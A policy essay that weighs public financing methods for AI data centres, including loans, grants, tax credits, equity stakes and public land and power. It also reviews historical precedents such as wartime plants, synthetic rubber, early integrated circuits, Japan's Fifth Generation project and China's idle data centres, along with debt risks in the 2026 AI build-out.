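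Any support for data centres ought to meet a condition already in the Act. Before using Title III, the president normally has to find that the product is essential to national defence, that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the support is the most cost-effective and practical way to get it. This is close to the economists' test of additionality. In 2026 it would have been hard to make these findings honestly for an ordinary commercial data centre, since companies were building as many as their suppliers allowed. It would have been easier for transformers or the specialised steel inside them. However, the requirement is a weaker protection than it appears, because the president can waive it in a declared national emergency.

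The Pentagon's 2026 request included $23.6 billion for Title III on top of $6.4 billion for critical minerals. It listed missiles, castings, microelectronics and batteries as uses, but not data centres. That money was also in the $350 billion package.

A grant's full cost is visible at the start and can't grow later, unlike a guarantee's. But if the product sells well, the company keeps both the grant and the profit. A grant can carry conditions, such as a minimum output in a war or a ban on moving the factory abroad.

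### Tax credits

Extending the chip-factory tax credit to AI servers and data centres, as OpenAI has requested, would need a new law. The credit repays 35% of what a company spends on a project, up from 25% before the 2025 tax act. Projects qualify only if construction begins by the end of 2026. A company that owes no tax can take the credit in cash, which would matter to a loss-making AI company.

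A wider credit could be very expensive. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $720 billion in 2026. If half of that qualified, a 35% credit would cost at least $126 billion in one year, more than twice what the Pentagon and the spy agencies together requested for their own compute.

Most of the credit would go to data centres that companies were building anyway. If it raised their qualifying spending by 10%, from $360 billion to $396 billion, the government would pay $138.6 billion for $36 billion of extra spending, or almost $4 for each extra dollar. Because chips and transformers are in short supply, some of the extra spending would go on higher prices.

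Every company that meets the rules for a tax credit gets it, so officials don't have to choose between Fluidstack and CoreWeave, and well-connected companies gain less from their connections. The owners also still lose most of their own money if a data centre fails. But officials can't pick out the data centres that matter to security either. Congress could narrow the rules to cover only secure buildings that reserve some capacity for emergencies, which would make the credit much cheaper and more useful.

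### Ownership stakes

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over, so the deal cost little new money. The stake was supposed to be passive, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the directors on most questions. By the end of the year Intel's shares had risen well above the government's price, giving taxpayers a paper gain that a grant would not have, though that gain doesn't show whether Intel built any more factories.

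Government stakes in companies partly answer Elizabeth Warren's objection that investors keep the gains while taxpayers carry the risk. The government can also get a stake as part of a loan. The Wolfspeed loan commitment includes warrants, or rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 7.5% of the company, according to *Wolfspeed loan* (Dina, 2026). Wolfspeed had left bankruptcy only a year earlier, and the loan would run for 30 years.

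The warrants may not cover the risk. If the loan has a 20% chance of default and 40% recovery, the expected loss on $1.5 billion is $180 million. To make that back from 7.5% of the company in the four cases out of five where it survives, the government would need the company to be worth about $3 billion more than it would be at the warrants' set price. This leaves out income from interest and fees. Shares are also worth least when loans fail, so the warrants would not offset loan losses in a slump.

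Taking shares in AI companies was still only an idea when President Trump suggested a federal "partnership" in June 2026. The effect on security would depend on how the government got the shares. If it bought new shares, the company would have more cash to build with, but 10% of a company worth $500 billion would cost about $50 billion. If it bought shares from existing investors, the money would go to them and add no compute. Demanding shares in return for permits or export licences would cost the government nothing at first, but it would work like an unpredictable tax and might deter other investors.

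A government can have some control over a data centre without owning it. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government took a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar right over a data centre might let the government block a sale to a foreign buyer. An ordinary contract could also do this, and could reserve chips for emergencies.

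A large stake in an AI lab would also give the government a conflict of interest. If Congress passed the kind of law that Dario Amodei proposed, officials would have to decide whether a lab could train its next model, and an order to wait might lower the value of the government's own shares. The government would also find it harder to treat the lab's competitors fairly in defence contracts.

The Pentagon sought more money for investments of this kind in its 2026 request, which included $1 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund. The fund could invest in AI hardware and quantum computing, among other things. After the first year, it was supposed to be financed by its investment returns and the sale or lease of government assets. The managers of a fund that has to support itself may choose profitable companies over those most important to security, and profitable companies can usually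 find private investors.

### Public land and power

The armed forces can lease land they don't currently need, but the law generally requires a fair market rent, in cash or in kind. The Army, which was considering data centres on its bases, could take part of the rent as compute and so get capacity without buying the chips. If a tenant went bankrupt, the Army would still own the land, though possibly with a half-finished building on it.

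A government usually contributes more by providing power than by providing land. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a 9.2-gigawatt gas-fired power plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, at a cost of about $33 billion. Japan is to finance it out of the $550 billion it promised to invest in the United States as part of a trade deal. The two governments are to split the income equally until Japan has recovered its money, after which the United States gets 90%.

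This costs American taxpayers more than it appears to. Japan provides the money, but it agreed to do so in exchange for lower American tariffs, so America gave up some tariff revenue. Other people in Ohio could also face higher gas prices or grid charges if the contracts don't protect them.

A power plant costs little compared with the AI data centres it supplies. According to Lehane's October letter, OpenAI's Stargate programme would cost $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 9.2 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $460 billion, and the Ohio plant would add about 7%. Where a lack of electricity is holding back construction, a government can therefore enable a lot of private building with relatively little public money. If AI demand collapsed, the plant could sell power to homes and factories for decades.

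The Ohio plant still has to buy turbines, which were scarce. If it only bought turbines that another power company would otherwise have bought, the country would gain no electricity. Public money would add more electricity if it helped a manufacturer expand its turbine factory.

### Conflicts of interest

The Pentagon's biggest reported loan talks were for weapons parts, but they involved the same office that was talking to Fluidstack. On 24 November 2026, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon was considering a $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation, a Californian start-up that uses AI and robots to make precision parts (Faturechi and Davis, 2026, *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr*). Hadrian would use the money to build a dozen factories. One of its investors is 1789 Capital, where the president's eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., is a partner.

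The $15 billion loan would be nearly twice Hadrian's valuation in August. Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff doubted Hadrian could grow and hire quickly enough, and that its chief executive gave nearly half a million dollars to Republican groups in July. If Hadrian defaulted and the government recovered 40% of the loan, it would lose $9 billion, almost half of the $20 billion that the Pentagon wanted for the office's entire lending programme.

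The Pentagon denied favouritism, saying political connections play "absolutely no role" in its decisions, according to Kimmins (2026), in *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm*. Trump Jr.'s lawyer said his client had no part in the proposal, and 1789 said it stays out of government contracts. Hadrian said the report mischaracterised the talks because the loan would be for a consortium of manufacturers, not one company, according to Faisal (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian*. By 25 November nobody had announced an approval.

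Hadrian's reply is relevant to the loan's risk, since several established manufacturers would be safer borrowers than one young company, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. Although nobody has published evidence that Trump Jr. asked for the loan, the officials who decide on it work for his father. A competitor that didn't get a loan couldn't tell whether it lost on merit.

The office's methods make this worse. Under President Biden it had an open application process, which people involved admitted was slow. ProPublica quotes a former official as saying that the Trump administration prefers "going out into the market and finding what it wants". Speed is useful when a shortage threatens the armed forces, but an open process leaves a record of who applied and why some were rejected. ProPublica had already reported that a White House aide intervened to secure Vulcan's $620 million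 loan, a few months after 1789 invested in the company. In June, House appropriators rejected a proposal to investigate the loan, Picon reported.

A government that lends to a company it also buys from has a conflict of interest, even when nobody has political connections. Former defence officials raised this concern about Hadrian, according to *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan* (The Intellectualist, 2026). If Hadrian owed the Pentagon $15 billion and bid for a contract, choosing a better competitor would make Hadrian less likely to repay. A loan to Fluidstack would create a more unusual conflict. One of Fluidstack's main customers is Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk, so repayment would depend partly on the success of a company the Pentagon had stopped buying from.

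In June a Senate panel proposed an oversight board, regular briefings and limits on the Pentagon's direct investments in company shares (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). These safeguards would help with deals like the one with MP Materials, but limits on buying shares might not cover an ordinary loan like the one reported for Hadrian. The Pentagon's inspector general had also begun an audit of how the department makes awards. Jamie Raskin, who is to lead the House Judiciary Committee from January, gave Hadrian until 7 December to hand over financial records (International Business Times, 2026, *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup In Talks For Reported $15 Billion Pentagon Loan*).

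Private lenders could provide another check by sharing the losses. If the government guaranteed only 80% of the $10 billion data-centre loan, its expected loss would fall from $1.8 billion to $1.44 billion. A bank with $2 billion of its own money at risk would also have a reason to find out who would rent the chips. If no bank would lend on those terms, officials should be able to explain what security benefit justifies the loan, and publish as much of their reasoning as secrecy allows.

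### The methods compared

| Method | Cost to the public | Control gained | Ease of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or guarantee | Low if borrowers repay; very high if many fail together | Whatever conditions the contract includes | Hard until the company repays |
| Rental contract | The full rent, but the government gets the compute | Use of the chips | Easy once the contract expires |
| Price floor | Nothing while prices are high; could be very high for chips | Little | Hard before the agreed date |
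| Title III grant | The whole grant, at the start | Conditions on output and location | Easy to stop new grants; hard to recover old ones |
| Tax credit | Very high, mostly for projects that companies planned anyway | Almost none, unless Congress limits who qualifies | Needs a new law, and current projects usually keep the credit |
| Ownership stake | The price of the shares, which the government may recover | From almost none to a veto, depending on the terms | The government can sell, but perhaps at a loss |
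| Public land | Little cash | Strong if the lease reserves compute | Hard during a long lease |
| Public power | High at the start, but electricity sales can repay it | A say in who gets the power | Rarely necessary, since other customers can use the power |

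## What happened when states built ahead of demand?

The United States used most of these methods in the Second World War, and historians know what became of the factories. Since then, governments have bought early computer chips for missiles, designed computers that hardly anyone wanted and paid for data centres that stood half empty. In each case it matters whether the state used what it paid for, because a government soon finds out whether a product it buys works but can't be sure that anyone will use the capacity it funds.

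### Factories that companies refused to build

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. American companies had built about 30,000 in total between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government bank set up during the Depression, offered the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright a loan at 3% interest for the full cost of a large engine plant. The company would repay the loan only from what the army and navy paid for its engines, and would keep the plant.

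*When the Government Owned Factories*, in American Affairs, recounts that Curtiss-Wright refused a loan to build a plant. Military orders might stop long before the plant had paid for itself, and adding the repayments to engine prices would have distorted the company's legally capped profits. The refusal is an unusually clear test of additionality, which is whether public money funds investment that would not otherwise happen.

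In response, the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940 as a subsidiary of the bank. The corporation paid for factories, kept ownership and leased them to companies, which could buy them after the war. The state therefore took the risk that a factory would be worthless in peacetime and left the company with the risk of running it badly. By 1945 the corporation had financed more than 2,300 facilities at a cost of $9.2 billion and owned 10% to 12% of the country's industrial capacity.

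Congress also tried a tax break, which let companies write off defence factories over five years. Companies used it for about $6.5 billion of facilities, but most of the projects were small. One of the corporation's lawyers thought the tax break shortened the period of risk but didn't remove the risk. Tax relief can be enough for a company that nearly wants to build, but it did little for a steelmaker like Bethlehem, whose chief executive thought the extra plant would have no commercial value.

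The corporation's cheapest programme was for machine tools, such as the lathes and mills that shape metal parts. Toolmakers remembered the War Department cancelling their contracts after the First World War and did not want to expand. So the government ordered tools before any factory had asked for them, and cancelled each order when a factory bought the tool. *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (Henderson, 1946), an account by the corporation's chairman, puts these orders at about $1.9 billion. It puts the government's net investment in the tools it had to take itself at under $3 million, less than 0.2% of that total.

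The tool programme cost so little only because the war created enormous demand. If peace had lasted, the government might have been left with many surplus lathes.

The corporation tried to act on each request within 24 hours, and its auditors later complained of "excessive disregard of cost". Its records were so poor that when the war ended it could not be sure it had got back every plant it had paid for. It was slowest where its political master, Jesse Jones, insisted on negotiating in person, as he did over aluminium. He offered the dominant producer, Alcoa, very generous terms. Less than 10% of the new aluminium capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

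After the war, the companies running the plants were often the natural buyers. A U.S. Steel subsidiary paid $65 million for government mills in Pennsylvania, which, with the rent it had already paid, was 73% of their wartime cost, according to Time's *Big Steel Buys Again*. The government had designed the mills to connect to the company's own works, so they were of little use to anyone else. Bethlehem paid the full cost, $22 million, for steelmaking plant on its own land, although Time's *Bethlehem Buys* reported estimates that some war plants were worth as little as 25% of cost.

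Plants outside the main industrial centres sold for less. Garin and Rothbaum (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, studied large plants that the military had placed there for safety. Most kept operating, either because a company bought them for a small fraction of their cost or because the government kept them for weapons production. Men born before the war in counties with these plants earned about 2.5% more as adults than men from similar counties without them.

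Garin and Rothbaum can't say whether the whole country gained, and they doubt that an automated modern factory would benefit the surrounding area as much. A data centre would probably bring even less benefit, since it employs few people once it is running.

### Synthetic rubber

The rubber programme is the best wartime precedent for the security argument, because the danger was real and many people had foreseen it. Lorries, aircraft and tanks could not run without rubber, and in early 1942 Japan captured Singapore and then nearly all the plantations that had supplied 97% of America's natural rubber. The American stockpile peaked in April at 634,152 long tons, about ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026).

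The government built 51 plants for about $700 million. Most of them helped make a general-purpose tyre rubber from butadiene, a gas, and styrene, a liquid. The hard part was producing the butadiene, which nobody in America made commercially. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which held important patents, designed the programme around making it from petroleum. The company stood to gain, since a rubber industry would buy by-products from its refineries.

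The process for making butadiene from petroleum was new, and it competed with aviation fuel for raw materials and equipment. Under pressure from Congress, officials added plants that made butadiene from alcohol, a simpler process. Up to June 1944, the alcohol plants produced about three-quarters of all butadiene. Some ran at twice their rated capacity.

Even so, the programme badly missed its targets in 1943, the year that planners thought would be decisive. Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, gives these figures:

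| Type of rubber | Tons wanted in 1943 | Tons produced | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose (Buna S) | 450,000 | 181,470 | 40% |
| Butyl, planned for inner tubes and other uses | 60,000 | 1,373 | 2% |
| All synthetic rubber | 596,000 | 217,235 | 36% |

Field thinks the shortage probably made it impossible to invade France that year, though landing craft were also scarce. In 1944 the country had more synthetic rubber than it could use, because most products also needed some natural rubber, and stocks of that were running out.

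Solo explained that the first 200,000 tons a year might have been of incalculable value to the war, but the 800,000th ton might have been worth nothing. A government committee had used the value of the first tons to justify the whole programme. Governments can make the same mistake with data centres if they use the value of the first ones to justify building more.

Stockpiling natural rubber might have been better than building synthetic rubber plants. Field calculates that buying enough natural rubber before the war to replace all the wartime synthetic would have cost about $600 million, plus $180 million for storage. Building and running the synthetic plants cost over $2.1 billion. The stockpile estimate is somewhat low, because the extra purchases would have exceeded a whole year of American imports at their 1941 peak and would surely have pushed up the price. But even if the rubber had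 cost twice as much, the total would have been about $1.4 billion. The main disadvantage of a stockpile is that it runs out, whereas the plants went on making rubber after the war.

Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, was a slower option. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, recommended subsidising 400,000 acres of it. That would have supplied about 71,400 long tons of rubber a year, roughly 12% of what the country used in 1939. His report disappeared, and Congress did not fund guayule until March 1942. The shrub takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much.

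Field blames Jones for much of the delay in building synthetic plants and buying rubber. In early 1941 Jones cancelled a plan for synthetic plants because he did not want to waste public money on them. He also refused to pay for moving rubber by rail from San Francisco, so ships lost time sailing on to New York. When a fire destroyed more than 15,000 long tons of rubber in a government warehouse, he reportedly said it was a good thing they had insured it. Jones judged this spending as a careful banker would judge a loan, by whether the money would come back. That test was poorly suited to spending meant as insurance against losing a war.

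This is the strongest historical reply to the objection that a security investment would lose money. But it depends on a danger like the one America faced in 1941, when it had almost no rubber of its own and a likely enemy stood between it and the plantations. America in 2026 has most of the world's advanced AI compute and companies eager to build more. Its nearest equivalent to the rubber problem is its reliance on chip factories in Taiwan, which another data centre would do little to reduce.

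### Who ended up with the rubber plants

The government found too few buyers for its main rubber plants in 1946, but the Korean War made them valuable again. In January 1952 President Truman told Congress that the country was using all its synthetic rubber capacity, but warned that the industry might need government support if natural rubber became much cheaper (Truman Library, 1952). Commercial demand kept growing, and in 1955 the government sold nearly all of the 27 plants it still owned. They had cost $500 million and had a book value of $160 million, Time reported.

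The sale was not very competitive. Each plant that made finished general-purpose rubber, except one in Los Angeles, attracted a single bid, from the company already running it. The butadiene plants drew more interest, but the previous operator was among the successful bidders for all but one. Solo blames this partly on patents. The operators had built their own patented processes into the government's plants, so an outsider who bought one would have owed them an unknown fee.

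The American rubber programme paid operators their costs plus a fixed fee, which also gave them little reason to improve. Streb compared it with the German programme and found that the German company IG Farben, which was paid fixed prices, improved its efficiency more. Sharing patents in the American programme led companies to hold back their best inventions.

Canada ended its programme differently. It found no private buyer for its wartime plant, so it made the plant a state-owned company and left it to compete. The company developed speciality products, also sold electricity and steam, and paid dividends to the Treasury. Solo thinks this approach would have suited part of the American industry too, with the government gradually selling shares, though a single company owning the whole industry would have been a monopoly.

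The American buyers had to promise that for ten years they could restart production within 180 days if the government asked. But they could have more time if they couldn't find workers or materials, and a war would cause those shortages. A government that reserves the right to use commercial AI chips in an emergency could end up with a similarly empty promise unless it tests switching them to government use beforehand.

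Another American Affairs article calls the rubber programme one of the largest and most successful industrial policies in American history, while Solo calls it a failure by its own objectives. The government created a lasting industry, but most of the rubber came after the year it had planned for, so the two assessments conflict less than they seem to.

### Chips for missiles and the Moon

In 1958 and 1959, American companies invented the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. The armed forces had been funding other ways to shrink electronics, but the army's small stackable modules and the air force's molecular electronics scheme both lost out to the new chips.

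The first chips were far too expensive for ordinary computers. In a missile or a spacecraft, though, low weight and reliability mattered more than price. NASA's contractors chose chips for the computer that would guide Apollo to the Moon, and the air force chose them for the guidance computer of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. The economist John Tilton traced what happened next in a 1971 study of the semiconductor industry:

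| Year | American sales of integrated circuits | Average price | Share for defence and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

These military and space purchases came to about $400 million from 1962 to 1968. The companies learned to make chips cheaply by making a lot of them, and civilian customers started buying as prices fell. Those customers would probably have bought chips eventually anyway, and nobody can say how much sooner they did so because of the government.

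Even so, the programme was fairly low-risk. If no civilian had bought a chip, the government would still have had working missiles and a computer that flew to the Moon. It did not need to forecast commercial demand, and it did not own chip factories that it might later have to sell. The companies kept the factories and what they had learned.

Government purchases could not have the same effect on AI compute in 2026, because the government is no longer the first customer. In 1962 it bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold, but in 2026 its agencies asked for only a small fraction of what private companies were spending. Its purchases could matter more for technologies with no commercial market yet, such as chips hardened for battle or secure ways to check what a data centre is running.

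### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project, on which it spent about $400 million, to build a new kind of computer for AI. Most AI researchers then thought that intelligent machines would work by applying logical rules to large stores of facts. The ministry therefore funded machines with many processors that could apply such rules at the same time, and called them the Fifth Generation.

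The engineers built the machines, and the project trained many researchers. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones, and writing down enough rules to make a machine intelligent proved much harder than people had hoped. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. When AI took off twenty years later, it used neural networks, which learn from examples, and ran on chips that Nvidia had developed for video games.

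Japan's aim was commercial, as the ministry wanted the country to lead in computing instead of following IBM. Other governments still responded as if they were in a race. The American defence research agency began a Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade, and Britain started a £350 million programme called Alvey. Both programmes produced some useful research, but the Japanese machines that had alarmed these governments turned out not to matter much.

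A data centre full of today's AI chips is less specialised than a Fifth Generation machine, since the chips can run almost any current model. But if the next important method needed much less compute or a different sort of chip, the government would still have bought too many chips or the wrong kind. A company can make the same mistake, but it usually loses its own money rather than taxpayers'.

### China's idle data centres

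China has the largest recent programme to build compute ahead of demand. Its national plan, "East Data, West Computing", began in 2022 and designated eight computing hubs. Four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and power are cheap, but most users are in the big eastern cities. Officials said in 2024 that direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan, about $6 billion.

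After ChatGPT appeared, local governments and companies across China also rushed to build AI data centres. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that they had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. It cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing resources were unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported that only 20% to 30% of such capacity was in use, and that developers had cancelled more than 100 projects in eighteen months, compared with 11 in 2023. The central government was planning a national network to sell the surplus.

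Some of the idle centres were too far from their users for services that need fast responses. Others had poor or mismatched chips, or were set up for customers to train their own models just as many of those customers switched to DeepSeek's. Local officials also had reasons to build that had little to do with AI, because data centres counted as investment and growth when the property market was weak.

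These rates come from 2024 and 2025, and growing use of AI has probably filled some of the empty capacity since. But by 2026 leading Chinese labs were short of good chips. A country can have both a shortage and a glut if its best engineers need thousands of fast chips in one place while its provinces own small clusters of slow ones. Counting Chinese data centres therefore overstates China's strength in AI.

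The programme may still prove worthwhile. Local governments and state telecoms companies own many of the sites, and they can put better chips into buildings that already have power. China is also using state-funded sites to support its own chipmakers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Some of this capacity is worth having because it brings Huawei orders, even if the chips are worse and customers are scarce.

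### Insurance against being cut off

The European Union and Britain also pay for AI compute, mostly because they worry that a foreign government or company could stop supplying them. This differs from the reason American companies give, since neither the EU nor Britain expects to beat America or China to superintelligence.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define AI sovereignty as the degree to which a country independently controls its AI technologies. They compare it with air power, where a country that buys its fighter aircraft abroad depends on the seller, and one that borrows another country's airfield can lose access. They suggest measuring sovereignty by the share of a country's total compute that it controls itself, and doing the same for frontier models.

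Europeans have some reason to worry. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have most of the European cloud market. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to many countries, including EU members such as Poland. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, before it took full effect. That month the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after America imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

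In February 2025 the EU announced a plan for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It wants up to five and set a target of €20 billion for them, with private investors paying most of the cost. In early 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing body so that it could support them. The European Commission had already received 76 expressions of interest. These show that many companies and regions would like a subsidised data centre, but they are weaker evidence that customers will rent the chips.

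Britain's programme is smaller and closer to buying for the state's own use. The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, which opened fully in 2025 and mainly serves researchers. It plans to increase public research compute twentyfold by 2030. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies, less than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spend on capital goods in a day. The government has also promised to buy up to £100 million of AI chips from British start-ups if they work well enough, as the Minuteman programme did on a larger scale.

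British support has wavered. In August 2024 a new government dropped an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, and in June 2025 it revived the project with up to £750 million. A country that wants computing capacity as insurance has to keep funding it even when budgets are tight.

The insurance argument sets a goal that is easier to meet than the race argument's, because a country can stop adding compute once it has enough for essential work, whatever anyone else builds. Making sure hospitals can run without an American cloud also doesn't threaten anyone.

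But the insurance only covers some losses. Nearly all these data centres use American chips, so it matters what the supplier cuts off:

| What a foreign supplier withdraws | What a domestic data centre with imported chips still offers |
|---|---|
| Cloud services | Most of what users need, if local staff can run it |
| New chips | The existing chips, until they fail or fall too far behind |
| Closed AI models | Compute for open-weight or domestic models |
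| Software updates and repairs | Compute that slowly becomes less reliable and less secure |

Losing a chip supply would also do damage more slowly than losing a rubber supply, because rubber gets used up while a country can keep using the chips it has. If a country's chips last six years and it has bought the same number every year, it loses a sixth of them in the first year of an embargo and still has half after three years. That gives it time to find another supplier, though its rivals will have better chips by then. But a ban on cloud services could take effect overnight. The insurance argument therefore supports having data centres under local control more than it supports building a very large number of them.

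The cost to the public depends on ordinary demand, as it does for America. Spread over six years, €20 billion is about €3.3 billion a year before running costs. If customers covered 80% of that, the public would pay the remaining €670 million or so a year. With a 2% chance each year of being cut off, the data centres would have to prevent about €33 billion of damage in a year when the cut-off happened to justify that spending. That much damage is plausible for a bloc of 450 million people. If customers covered nothing, the data centres would have to prevent about €167 billion.

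Clancy and Naugle also warn that a country can secure one input and then run short of another, such as electricity or skilled staff. Europe has expensive power and slow grid connections, so it could buy the chips for a gigafactory and then wait years to switch them on.

### How much carries over to AI

An American Affairs article draws on the Defense Plant Corporation to argue that America now needs a public bank for strategic industries. It says the country's main problem in rebuilding industry is getting capital to the right places. That may be true of mining or shipbuilding, but it fits AI data centres poorly, because in 2026 they were attracting capital faster than suppliers could deliver chips, transformers and sites.

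The wartime corporation also had an almost certain buyer. It built aircraft plants because the army had said how many aircraft it wanted, and the army then used those aircraft. No government has published a comparable figure for AI compute, and the Pentagon's $46 billion request doesn't contain one.

Officials in the rubber programme lacked the technical knowledge to judge Standard Oil's design, so they accepted one that suited the company. Governments face a similar risk when they ask how much compute national security needs, because they will get much of their advice from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon. They need their own engineers who can tell whether a cheaper design would do, as alcohol plants did for rubber.

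Wartime factories also lasted much longer than AI chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 billion data centre consists of $6 billion of chips, which last six years, and $4 billion of buildings, cooling and power equipment, which last thirty. If each part loses value evenly over its life, after six years the chips are worth nothing and the buildings and equipment are worth $3.2 billion, or 32% of the data centre's original cost. The rubber plants were also at 32% of their cost in 1955, but most had been open for about twelve years by then, and they could still make rubber. The data centre would need another $6 billion of chips to operate.

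A government could copy the lease but own only the land, building and grid connection, leaving the tenant to supply the chips, which age fastest. In the example, the state would then risk $4 billion instead of $10 billion, and if the tenant left after six years, the state would still have most of what it paid for. This would not help a company that can't finance its chips, but in 2026 sites and power were often scarcer than financing.

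History is also a biased guide, because people study the programmes that became famous. In 1976 an American energy agency commissioned Samuelson's *The U.S. government synthetic rubber program, 1941-1955* to look for lessons about commercialising new energy technology, and advocates of industrial policy still cite the rubber programme. Far fewer people have heard of molecular electronics. Suppose governments start 20 programmes, 5 succeed, and historians write about all 5 successes but only 2 of the 15 failures. A reader would see a success rate of 71% (5 of 7) when the true rate was 25%.

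The bias can work the other way for insurance, which, as Field points out, can look wasteful if nothing goes wrong. If America had built a large rubber stockpile in 1940 and Japan had never attacked, historians would probably have treated it as a blunder. So it isn't fair to judge a compute reserve only by whether anyone ends up needing it. Before building one, officials should write down what danger it is for, how likely they think that danger is and how much compute they would need, so that later critics can check whether the spending was reasonable.

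## If the private boom failed, would security justify a rescue?

Public money adds very little while private investors are paying for as many data centres as suppliers can deliver. If those investors stopped, this objection to public spending would mostly disappear, and the American government would have to decide whether security justified a rescue.

### Who owes what to whom

The largest technology companies pay for many of their data centres with their own cash, but outside lenders are covering a growing share of the cost. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres worldwide will cost about $2.9 trillion up to 2028. The bank expects the big companies' own cash to cover about $1.4 trillion of this, and private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, to cover another $800 billion or so.

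Some of the debt is hard to see. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana belongs to a separate company, in which Meta holds 20% of the shares and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold the rest. The project sold $27.3 billion of bonds, which don't appear on Meta's balance sheet. Meta's initial lease on the campus lasts four years, but Meta has promised to cover part of the loss if such sites turn out to be worth less than agreed. By Feeley's account, Meta's maximum loss on all its ventures of this kind was $68.4 billion at the end of September 2026.

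Suppliers also guarantee their customers' debts. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for a data centre campus in southern Ohio. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, would build the campus and lease it to OpenAI. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would rely on Nvidia's credit instead (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*).

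American bankruptcy law gives a landlord good reason to want such a promise. A bankrupt tenant can walk away from a twenty-year lease, and the landlord can then claim only about three years of the lost rent and may collect only part of that.

The companies signed the deal on 17 August with a limit of $105 billion. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) links the reduction to worries about circular financing, in which Nvidia's money helps create the demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 4.5% during trading on the day the larger figure came out.

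Most of the reduction, though, came from covering less of the site. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts of computing planned there, with an option on the rest. If the $250 billion was for all 8 gigawatts, the same terms for 4.25 would have come to about $133 billion. On that assumption, Nvidia cut its guarantee per gigawatt by roughly a fifth.

According to Nvidia's quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026), its guarantee covers only defined parts of the rent and power bills, and only after certain defaults by the tenant. The guarantee shrinks over the twenty-year lease and ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. It starts in nine stages, as SB Energy finishes each part of the site. Nvidia expects the first stage in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. If OpenAI failed in 2027, Nvidia would therefore owe little or nothing on the Ohio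 campus, and SB Energy and its lenders would be left with an unfinished site.

By 25 October, Nvidia's guarantees had a combined limit of $118 billion, and it had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Nvidia made a profit of $59.7 billion in the three months to July, so at that rate less than two quarters' profit would cover the Ohio guarantee. But OpenAI is most likely to default in a slump that also hurts Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia's profits fell by 80%, the same payment would take more than two years' profit. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payout, as Feeley notes, but it couldn't do so if it were bankrupt.

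### What a bankruptcy would destroy

A chip works just as well after its owner goes bankrupt. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a court holds off creditors while a company keeps operating and reduces its debts, or sells its assets. Someone who buys a $10 billion data centre for $3 billion has much less debt to repay than the first owner, and so can charge lower rents. The country still has the compute, even though the investors have lost $7 billion.

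The telecoms crash of 2001 and 2002 is a fair precedent. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on undersea and overland cables, went bankrupt in January 2002, but its network kept running.

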